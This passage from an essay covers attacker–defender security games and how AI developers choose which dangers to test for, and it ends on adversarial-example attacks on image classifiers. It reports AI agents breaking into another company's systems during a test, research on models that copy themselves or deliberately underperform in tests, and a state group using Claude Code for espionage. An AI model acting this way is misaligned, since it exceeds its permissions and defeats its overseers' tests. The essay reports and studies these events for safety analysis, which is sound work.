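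One of their results is that a target can be too secure. Suppose the town's attacker cares only about getting through, so he takes the route with less cover. With cover of 0.5 in the north and 0.4 in the south, he goes south and does 36 in damage. A neighbouring town then lends the defender guards free of charge, and he uses them to raise the southern cover to 0.6. The attacker now goes north and does 50 in damage, so the extra guards have increased the loss by 14. This cannot happen when the attacker wants to do the most damage, because extra cover never raises the most he can do.

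The same knowledge can help the defender. If he knows that this attacker only wants to get through, he can put slightly more than half his cover in the north and the rest in the south. The attacker then goes south and causes damage of just over 30, compared with 37.5 under the equalising division.

Bier and her colleagues also compared a single defender with several independent ones. When owners protect their own buildings, part of the benefit to each is that the attacker may choose someone else's. The neighbours respond, and together they spend more than a single defender would. Bier imagines a technology that makes skyscrapers invulnerable but is affordable only for those over 100 storeys. If terrorists then attacked 99-storey buildings instead, the owners of the tallest towers would benefit, but the public would gain very little.

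Guarding similar targets is almost pointless when there are many of them. With one unit of cover and ten routes that would each do 60 units of damage, the formula gives a loss of 54, and with a hundred routes it gives 59.4. Bier and her colleagues found that when defence costs money and the targets look alike to the defender, he should eventually protect none of them as their number grows. He does better to concentrate on a few that stand out, or to make attacks harder in general. While attacks are easy, making them harder also makes guards more useful, because the two together may deter the attacker, but guards become less useful once attacks are very unlikely.

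The model also implies that a defender should usually announce his defences. If he has placed them well, the attacker will see that the valuable targets are hard to reach and choose a less damaging one, or not attack at all. Bier accepts several exceptions. An air marshal cannot be divided between flights, so it is better to keep secret which flights have one. Computer security teams set up decoy machines, known as honeypots, which work only if the intruder does not recognise them. A defender who has spent his money on the wrong targets may also prefer to keep his defences secret.

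### Metal detectors and displacement

The best-known evidence that attackers switch in this way comes from airports. The United States began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and other countries soon followed. Before then, hijackers around the world seized more than 16 aircraft a quarter, according to *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003).

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to see what happened to other kinds of attack. Their statistical model let each kind depend on its own past and on the past of the others, and then tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. Sandler gives the estimated changes after the detectors arrived:

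| Kind of attack | Change per quarter |
|---|---|
| Hijackings of aircraft | 14 fewer |
| Other hostage-taking, such as kidnappings | Almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |

By these figures, the two increases together were larger than the fall in hijackings. But the estimates depend on the statistical method, and in an earlier study Enders, Sandler and Jon Cauley put the fall at almost 11.

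Fortifying embassies had a similar effect. After the United States fortified its missions in October 1976, attacks on its diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but terrorists killed more diplomats and soldiers outside the protected compounds. In both cases, displacement could leave the defender worse off, because the terrorists' second choice of attack could do more harm than their first. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, point out that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings.

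Metal detectors were introduced around 1973, but the risk of arrest and a long prison term may also explain part of the fall in hijackings. Landes shows in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that the authorities caught every offender from 1973 to 1976, and that sentences from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* found that security policies significantly reduced only hijackings without a terrorist purpose. If that is right, many of the people the detectors stopped were not terrorists who then turned to kidnapping, so part of the rise in kidnappings needs another explanation.

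Estimates of the total effect are also uncertain. CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings*, a US Justice Department summary of the research, reports an average increase of about 6.8 attacks of other kinds per period. When it counts hijackings and other attacks together, the effect of airport security is no longer statistically significant. This could reflect complete displacement or data too poor to show a real benefit. A Public Safety Canada summary reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures.

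Criminologists have long found that displacement is far from inevitable, and that preventing one kind of crime sometimes reduces others nearby, an effect they call a diffusion of benefits. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, looked for both effects among groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were introduced, and found a complicated mixture of the two.

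The mixture makes sense if attackers switch only when the alternative serves their purpose. A group that wants publicity, ransom or the release of prisoners can get all three from a kidnapping, but kidnapping doesn't help a man who hijacks an aircraft to get to Cuba. The calculation above lets the attacker move freely from the north of the town to the south, so calculations like it probably exaggerate displacement when a new route would require different skills or achieve something different. But terrorists who take hostages have shown that they can switch, and a government that judges metal detectors only by the number of hijackings will overestimate their benefit.

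### Defences that voters can see

Displacement is a good argument for measures that hinder every kind of attack, such as intelligence work or cutting off a group's money. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita has argued that governments seeking re-election have a reason to spend too much on visible defences against particular tactics and too little on hidden work that would help against all of them, because voters can see a metal detector but not an informer inside a terrorist group. This bias gets worse as terrorists have more tactics to choose from.

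Suppose the town council can either hire guards for another 0.3 units of cover or pay for secret intelligence that stops two attacks in five, whatever the route. The guards would reduce the loss from 37.5 to 26.25, and the intelligence would reduce it to 22.5. The council should choose intelligence, but residents would then see no new guards on either road, and if an attack succeeded, the council would find it hard to show that it had done anything.

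Politics can distort the choice of places as well as tactics. Bier reports that Congress guaranteed each American state 0.75% of certain terrorism-preparedness grants, so about 40% of the money was split equally regardless of size or risk. A programme for the cities in greatest danger grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. An official in a rural county of Washington state said the county was getting equipment it would not use, and that Seattle needed the equipment more.

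Some spending on visible defences may be worth more than the model implies. Terrorists try to frighten people far beyond their immediate victims, so a visible guard who reassures the public has some value even if he only moves the attack elsewhere. A visible defence may also deter an attacker who would not have known about an informer. These benefits justify some visible protection, but they don't justify dividing money without considering where attackers are likely to go next.

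### Attackers who shape the forecast

An attacker can influence where a defender places his guards by feeding him false evidence beforehand. In the spring of 1944 the Allies were preparing to land in Normandy, while most German commanders expected the main landing at the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The Allied plan Operation Fortitude aimed to strengthen that expectation, along with fears of a landing in Norway. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England under General George Patton, gave it dummy landing craft and false radio traffic, and used double agents to report on it to the Germans.

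The deception continued after the landings of 6 June. Three days later Juan Pujol García, a Spanish double agent whom the British called Garbo, told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion meant to draw reserves away from the Pas-de-Calais. The Germans kept strong forces there for weeks. The Allies were reading many German coded messages, so they could check which parts of the story the Germans believed.

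Historians disagree about how much Fortitude achieved, because the Germans already had good reasons to expect the shorter crossing, which offered better air cover and a more direct road to Germany. The Allies were reinforcing a preconception, which is easier than creating one. The Germans mistook the main invasion for a minor one and held back troops for an attack that never came, an error similar to that of the defender who thinks the south can do only 12.

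Gan and colleagues study a subtler deception, against a defender who learns from experience. The defender tries different arrangements of guards, watches which targets the attacker chooses, and works out what the attacker wants. The attacker knows this and can imitate an attacker with different aims. In one example, a single guard protects two buildings that are equally valuable to the defender, while the attacker values building A three times as highly as building B. If the attacker behaves honestly, the defender learns to guard A three quarters of the time and expects to lose 0.25. If he acts as though he valued both buildings equally, the defender guards each building half the time and expects to lose 0.5.

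They prove that an attacker of this kind can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to his maximin strategy, the division with the best worst case. In the town, that is the equalising split of 62.5% and 37.5%, which the defender could have calculated before he began, so he has learned nothing useful. An attacker who only wants to get through would pretend to care about damage, so the defender would give up the arrangement that held his loss to just over 30 and go back to losing 37.5.

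A defender can make this lie unprofitable by not following the lesson exactly. Suppose he sets coverage of the north at 0.615, slightly less than the equalising split requires. An attacker pretending to want the most damage must then go north, where he meets more guards than if he had been honest. Gan and colleagues show how to compute the best set of such responses in advance. In randomly generated games, these responses gave the defender significantly better results than ignoring manipulation did.

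The theorem also puts a limit on the harm. A defender who knows how much he would lose on each route can always keep his loss to at most 37.5, so an attacker who lies only about his own aims, and keeps acting on the lie, cannot push the loss any higher. Fortitude had no such limit, because it misled the Germans about the routes themselves. Gan and colleagues also leave out an attacker who drops the pretence once the guards are in place, since the defender would then notice and the interaction would become more complicated. That is reasonable for airport patrols, which repeat every day, but an invader needs to surprise the defender only once.

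### Where the models fail

In the town model, the defender can divide his guards as finely as he likes, and half cover halves the damage. In reality, half a garrison may stop nothing. If a road is safe only when all the guards are on it, a fixed split protects neither road, and the defender can get back to 37.5 only by choosing a road at random each night and keeping the choice secret. Attackers may also adjust their effort in response to better defences. Zhuang and Bier found that an attacker may try harder, to compensate for a lower chance of success, or reduce his effort because the attack is no longer worthwhile. They do not expect anyone to base specific decisions on their model, because its inputs are so hard to estimate.

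Small errors in those quantities matter most when there are several defenders. At the best division the attacker is indifferent between the routes, so a slight mistake about his preferences can change which one he takes. A single defender who has equalised his losses loses 37.5 either way, but if the north and the south belong to different towns, the mistake can change which town is attacked. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, found that earlier solutions for several defenders were highly sensitive to such errors. They instead assumed an attacker who usually but not always picks his best target, and under that assumption they could find solutions that tolerate small errors.

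A much more serious problem is that the defender must list the routes before using the formula. Suppose the attacker can also reach the town by river and do 50 in damage, but nobody in the town has thought of this. With very few guards, the omission makes no difference, because the attacker can do more damage by road. Once total cover reaches about 0.67, an attack by road also does 50, so adding guards to the roads no longer reduces the loss. The defender expects to lose 37.5 with one unit of cover and nothing with two, but he loses 50 in both cases. If he had known about the river, he could have spread one unit over all three routes and lost 42.9.

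Hijackers found ways around the metal detectors. Some carried plastic guns, while others brandished bottles that they said held flammable liquid and threatened to set themselves on fire. Sandler criticises the authorities for failing to anticipate these methods and for responding slowly to them. Meanwhile, other hijackers learned each new method from news reports.

Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, offer a partial remedy. They modelled an attacker who chooses among ten American urban areas partly for a motive the defender cannot observe, and they estimated the weight of that motive from two hypothetical experts' rankings of the areas. When the model included only population and expected property losses, the weight was 31% for one expert and 40% for the other. Adding air traffic and bridge traffic reduced it to 24% and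 18%. A large weight is a sign that the analyst's account of what the attacker wants is missing something important. But the method only divides money among the ten areas already on the list, so it cannot be used to identify a target the analyst has left out.

Measures that do not depend on the route are more useful here. The intelligence that stops two attacks in five would reduce the loss by river from 50 to 30, even though nobody in the town knew the river was a danger. This works only if the informers hear about an attack by boat and report it. They may not report it, because the people who instruct them use the same list of routes as the people who post the guards, and the river is not on it.

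## How AI developers and regulators choose which dangers to test for

An AI model could contribute to many kinds of harm, and a good test for even one of them can take months to build, so someone has to choose which dangers to test for. A danger that nobody chooses gets no test and often no special safeguard. The largest AI developers explain their choices in published safety frameworks. Since 2025, a European Union code of practice has also named some of the dangers for them.

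### From a feared harm to a test

Developers turn a feared harm into a test in four stages. They describe a scenario, find the step where an AI system would help, choose a measurable proxy for that step, and set the threshold at which a result triggers extra safeguards.

A novice with a science degree but no laboratory experience who wanted to release a known, dangerous virus would have to obtain materials, grow the virus in a laboratory and find a way to spread it. Evaluators often assume that a chatbot would help most with the laboratory work, because trained biologists know a great deal that no manual explains. They cannot ask volunteers to grow a dangerous virus, so they give the model written questions about virology or watch novices work with a harmless virus. The developer then decides how much help is too much. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company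 meets new laws in California and the EU, sets the limit at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats, meaning help beyond what they could have got from the tools available in 2021.

| Stage | In this example | What the developer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A novice releases a known virus | The attacker to worry about is unskilled |
| The AI system's help | Explaining laboratory work and finding errors | Lack of laboratory skill is what stops such people now |
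| Stand-in | Virology questions, or work with a harmless virus | People or models that do well on it would do well at the real task |
| Threshold | "Meaningful" help compared with 2021 | Less help than this is tolerable, and the safeguards will work |

A wrong assumption at any stage can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose the man has a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 30% chance of spreading the virus. If the steps are independent, his chance of success is

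0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

A model that doubles an attacker's chance of succeeding in the laboratory raises his overall chance of success to 6 in 1,000. A model that doubles his chance of getting the materials has the same effect, but a test of laboratory work would find no added risk from that model.

OpenAI partly allows for poor tests. It treats the best performance its testers can get from a model as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of it, and it counts a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. Yet it also says that some evaluations can help to rule a threshold out, which is hard to reconcile with treating each score as a lower bound. A low score can rule something out only if the testers have left a wide enough margin for what users will discover. These precautions help when a test is too easy or too hard, but not when nobody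 has written a test for a danger.

### The rules in force in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit selection rule. A capability gets onto the company's main list only if it meets all five of its criteria, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out. The danger has to be:

- plausible, meaning that OpenAI can trace a path from the AI system to the harm
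- measurable, meaning that a test can track the ability behind it
- severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- net new, meaning that people could not already do it at that scale or cost with older tools
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that the damage comes at once or nobody can undo it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework selected three categories of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up their own development. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests and does not specify what OpenAI would do about a model that reached Critical.

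Measurability is an odd criterion to use alongside severity, because a danger can be severe even when nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI partly addresses this with a separate group of research categories, for which it is still developing threat models and tests. According to its announcement, these include models that copy themselves, models that deliberately do badly in tests, and nuclear and radiological weapons. The company puts biology ahead of nuclear weapons because a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge that the company cannot properly study, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment. This argument is easier to defend than the French generals' similar belief that a route was too difficult to matter, because governments guard and count fissile material and no chatbot can supply it.

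Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to rely on fixed capability levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original version of the policy, in which each level required certain protections and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Later versions kept this approach until February, when Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, citing more than two years of experience with its benefits and shortcomings. Under the version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports, with provisions for outside review. It no longer makes the same promise to pause, though Anthropic notes in its log of changes that it can still do so. The rewritten policy concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. A risk report leaves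 more room for judgement than a fixed level. This helps if the level was set in the wrong place, but also makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to argue that a risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", which for deliberate misuse cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, welcomes the new capability levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

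Under the EU's code, developers choose only some of the risks they assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must always assess four: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that, for every risk they identify, they must write scenarios of how the harm could come about. The code is voluntary, but the chairs who drafted its safety chapter stress in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that it is a way of complying with mandatory obligations under the EU's AI Act.

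| Rules | Who makes the list | What puts a danger on it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company | All five criteria | High and Critical thresholds |
| Anthropic's policy | The company | Its judgement of catastrophic risk | Risk reports, with provision for outside review |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The company | Its judgement of severe risk | Capability levels, with security and deployment measures |
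| EU code | The drafters name four risks, and the developer must look for more | The code itself, or the developer's search | Scenarios, analysis, then a decision on whether the risk is acceptable |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm also varies between documents. Its Frontier Governance Framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far lower than the threshold in its Preparedness Framework. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe under the first framework but not the second.

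OpenAI began to revise its rules in the summer of 2026 because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, and because an upcoming model, Astra, seemed to have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. Most of that framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before each new stage of training, internal use and release. These reviews affect the timing of tests more than the choice of dangers to test for, and the April 2025 list of dangers appears to have still been in force at the end of November.

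OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, suggests an approach that would depend much less on lists of dangers. All developers would share thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor its models' reasoning and behaviour. Such a threshold can work without anyone foreseeing a particular attack, so it offers some protection against dangers missing from every list. But developers cannot tell from a perplexity score who might misuse a model or how, so they would still need threat models to decide what else to protect.

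### Persuasion, on one list and off another

Persuasion was one of four categories tracked in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023. In April 2025 the company moved it outside the framework, planning to address it through rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that experts were split over the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and attention to new threats and others expressing concerns. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks.

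The last of OpenAI's criteria is the hardest for persuasion to meet. Public opinion usually changes slowly, and opponents can respond, so the harm is rarely instantaneous and often reversible. But an election result is much harder to reverse, even if voters later change their minds.

Better evidence on what AI persuasion can do came in June 2026, when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about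 something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 132 | None | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About eight paid hours of research | 4.6 |

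The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups that number predicted persuasion very well. Accuracy mattered much less, because people could barely tell which partners had given them false information. A tester who judged models on eloquence or emotional appeal might have underrated their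 persuasiveness.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

The effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered the policy questions a second time. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. The participants had also all agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas a campaign would struggle to get most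 voters to chat with an AI for 14 minutes.

These results make it hard to leave persuasion out on the grounds that nobody can measure it. They are less useful for judging how severe the harm could be. A lasting shift of two points could decide a close vote if an AI talked to enough voters, but the experiments did not test whether it could reach them, and rival campaigns might offset the shift by using the same models. The persuasive effect faded over time, which supports OpenAI's view that much of the harm is reversible, though not for an operation in the last few days before an election.

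Google DeepMind made the opposite decision from OpenAI and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). It then developed experiments that compare people who get no AI help with people who talk to an ordinary model and people who talk to a model instructed to steer them. The experiments measure changes in both belief and behaviour. In March 2026 it still called the level "exploratory" (Google DeepMind, 2026).

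OpenAI uses the same word for its own work on manipulation, which the EU code put on the company's list of risks. Its Frontier Governance Framework defines the risk, including election interference, but gives it no tiers like those for biology or cyberattacks. The company argues that monitoring after release works better against such operations than testing beforehand. The inequality from the Ardennes applies here, so monitoring is enough if an operation takes longer to do its damage than OpenAI takes to notice it and close the accounts. This is plausible for a propaganda network that needs months to build an audience, but less so for a burst of messages on the eve of a vote. OpenAI also cannot monitor people who use another company's model or run one on their own computers.

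### Novices and experts in biology

In OpenAI's tiers for biology, Tier 2 is the first that marks a serious danger, and a model reaches it by helping novices, like the man in the virus example, to create known threats. Tier 3 is for models that help an expert develop a new kind of threat or can carry out the whole process without people. A model that only "lowers barriers to experts" stays in Tier 1.

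There is good reason to worry about novices. If only a few thousand people can make a weapon, governments have some chance of watching them, but they cannot watch everyone with a science degree. Novices also have more room to improve. Someone with a 5% chance of completing a laboratory step could become several times more likely to succeed, while an expert with a 90% chance can gain very little.

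In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption about novices directly. They randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without an instructor on tasks modelled on the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials.

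The main result showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

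The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates that occurred, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results leaned towards a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

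Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27%. The models' high scores on written biology tests had suggested similar results. But the models often gave the novices incorrect DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Some laboratory skills are apparently easier to learn by watching a person do them.

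Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those tested, and users have had more practice. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so it could not detect any help a model might give with those steps.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a document on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

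This does not contradict the trial, which tested novices with models a year older, but it raises doubts about starting with the novice. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people get more from AI because they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. If so, a model could significantly help a well-funded group with its own scientists while doing little for an undergraduate. Under OpenAI's tiers, such a model might stay in Tier 1 if the group wanted a known weapon and needed help only to make it faster or more reliably. A model that good would probably help some novices too, but the trial is a reason not to assume so.

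History gives little support to the picture of the attacker as a lone novice. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at an army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. But novices may be rare in this record because they lacked the skill, which AI might change. Both arguments are reasonable, and the expense of testing with both novices and experts would be far smaller than the harm from being wrong about either group.

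### What people have used AI for so far

Developers also publish reports on the misuse they find. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. In September 2025 the company noticed that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few decisions. The group broke into a few of its targets. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers down.

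Every list of dangers to test for already included cyberattacks, so the tested danger matched the recorded one in this case, but the details matched less well. Anthropic's policy at the time treated cyberattacks as a subject for further study and set no formal threshold for them. OpenAI's second tier for cyberattacks covers the help a model gives to small organisations, whereas Anthropic attributed GTG-1002 to a state. A state already has hackers, and it mostly gained labour. Several outside security experts also complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

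Most of the other reported cases are more ordinary crimes. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, and a chatbot that helped write messages for romance scams. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had shut down more than 40 networks since early 2024, and that most of the people behind them had added AI to methods they already used. Its February 2026 report included a dating scam run from Cambodia and swindlers who posed as lawyers to cheat people who had already been defrauded. Most of the influence operations OpenAI found had reached few real people.

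The numbers for sexual imagery are far larger. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X tightened its restrictions in January after governments protested.

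The frameworks have no separate category for fraud or sexual imagery. Developers forbid both in their terms of use and try to block them with filters, but a filter's failure to stop a scam does not trigger a threshold or delay a release.

AI companies' threat reports give a biased count of misuse. A company finds misuse only on its own service, mainly of the kinds its investigators look for, and chooses which cases to publish. It cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. The reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse occurs, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

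### Common harms and catastrophes

Critics of the frameworks argue that developers use their best tests on dangers that may never occur, while people are already losing money and dignity. The definition of severe harm contributes to this focus. If a scam costs each of a million victims $1,500, the total loss of $1.5 billion exceeds the threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. But the scam does not meet the definition, because no single incident costs more than $1,500. Total losses on this scale are plausible. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI for 2024, mostly from fraud, though the FBI figure does not separate out losses involving AI.

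Common harms are also easier to defend against in one respect, because defenders can find out whether a defence works. A bank that tries a new warning message will know within weeks whether fewer customers send money to scammers, but a developer with a filter against biological weapons may never learn whether it has stopped anyone.

The case for the frameworks is that a record of past misuse is nearly useless for judging the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a danger has a 1% chance each year of killing a million people. On average it kills 10,000 people a year, but the chance that ten years pass without any deaths is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A defender who relied on that record would spend nothing on the danger. Even a danger with a 50% chance of striking each year has a one in eight chance of not striking for three years, and powerful chatbots have not been in public use for much longer than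 that.

However, an empty record is not evidence for the 1%. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death a year and the record looks the same. Anyone who can invent the probability can justify any amount of spending on any danger. The estimate therefore has to come from evidence about the steps leading to the disaster, such as whether novices with AI get further in a laboratory, whether groups have tried, and what stopped them. The null result of Hong and colleagues should lower the estimate for novices using 2025 models, but only slightly because the interval is so wide.

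OpenAI's criterion of irremediable harm is a sensible reason to test for biological weapons before release and to rely more on monitoring for scams. After releasing a model, a developer can watch for fraud, improve its filters and close accounts, so a mistake about fraud costs money and takes some weeks to correct. It cannot correct a mistake about an epidemic in that way. The Grok case shows the danger of relying on correction, since the women and children in the pictures cannot get them back.

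The argument also assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. Once a company publishes the weights, a mistake about fraud or sexual images is as permanent as any other. Developers of open-weight models therefore have reason to test for these common harms as well before release.

Work on one kind of danger does not always take money from work on the other. Investigators who look for suspicious accounts can find a spy, a swindler or someone asking about viruses. Specialised tests are harder to share, and a team that spends a year on a virology trial cannot spend that year studying romance scams. None of the published frameworks contains a rule for dividing a budget between the two kinds of danger.

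## How red teams choose attacks on AI systems

Once a developer has decided which dangers matter, a red team still has to choose which attacks to try. For about a decade, much of the academic research on attacking AI studied one attack, making a tiny change to a picture so that a computer misidentifies it. Researchers could measure the attack precisely, but critics doubted that real attackers had any reason to use it. The same doubt now applies to many tests of language models.

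### The small-perturbation attack

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". In 2013 researchers showed that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had previously labelled correctly by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Inputs designed to cause such mistakes are called adversarial examples.

Security researchers turned this discovery into a threat model with an exact rule. To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers x that record the brightness of its pixels. The attacker adds a second list, δ, and may choose any δ that satisfies

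‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The left side is the size of the attacker's change, and ε is the largest size allowed. The value of p determines how to measure size. If p is infinity, the size is the largest change to any one pixel, and researchers often set ε to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. If p is 2, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because a picture has so many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction lowers the total by

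10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.

A picture that scored 2 now scores −1 and is no longer classified as a cat, although no pixel has changed by more than 3% of the range.

Real classifiers are more complicated, so researchers find the harmful direction by computing the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the classifier's error. They use it to search for the worst change within the limit:

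δ_adv = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label and L measures the error. The classifier's robustness score is the share of test pictures that it still labels correctly after the attack.

This made research convenient. Large collections of labelled pictures already existed, a program could make the attacks and count the mistakes, and two laboratories that used the same ε could compare their results. The fixed limit also let researchers prove that some classifiers would withstand every permitted change to a given picture. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier. They add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

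If the search for the worst change gets stuck, the score makes a weak defence look strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that some defences only made the gradient useless to standard attacks, and then got round seven of the nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. One warning sign is a classifier that seems to do better against an attacker who knows its inner workings than against one who does not. The better-informed attacker could always ignore that knowledge, so he cannot really be weaker.

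### Simpler ways to fool a classifier

A more basic objection is that few attackers need to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes invisible, but could not find a compelling one. The table gives their examples of attackers under other constraints.

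| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| An exact likeness to the original | No compelling case |
| The content | A pirate crops a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
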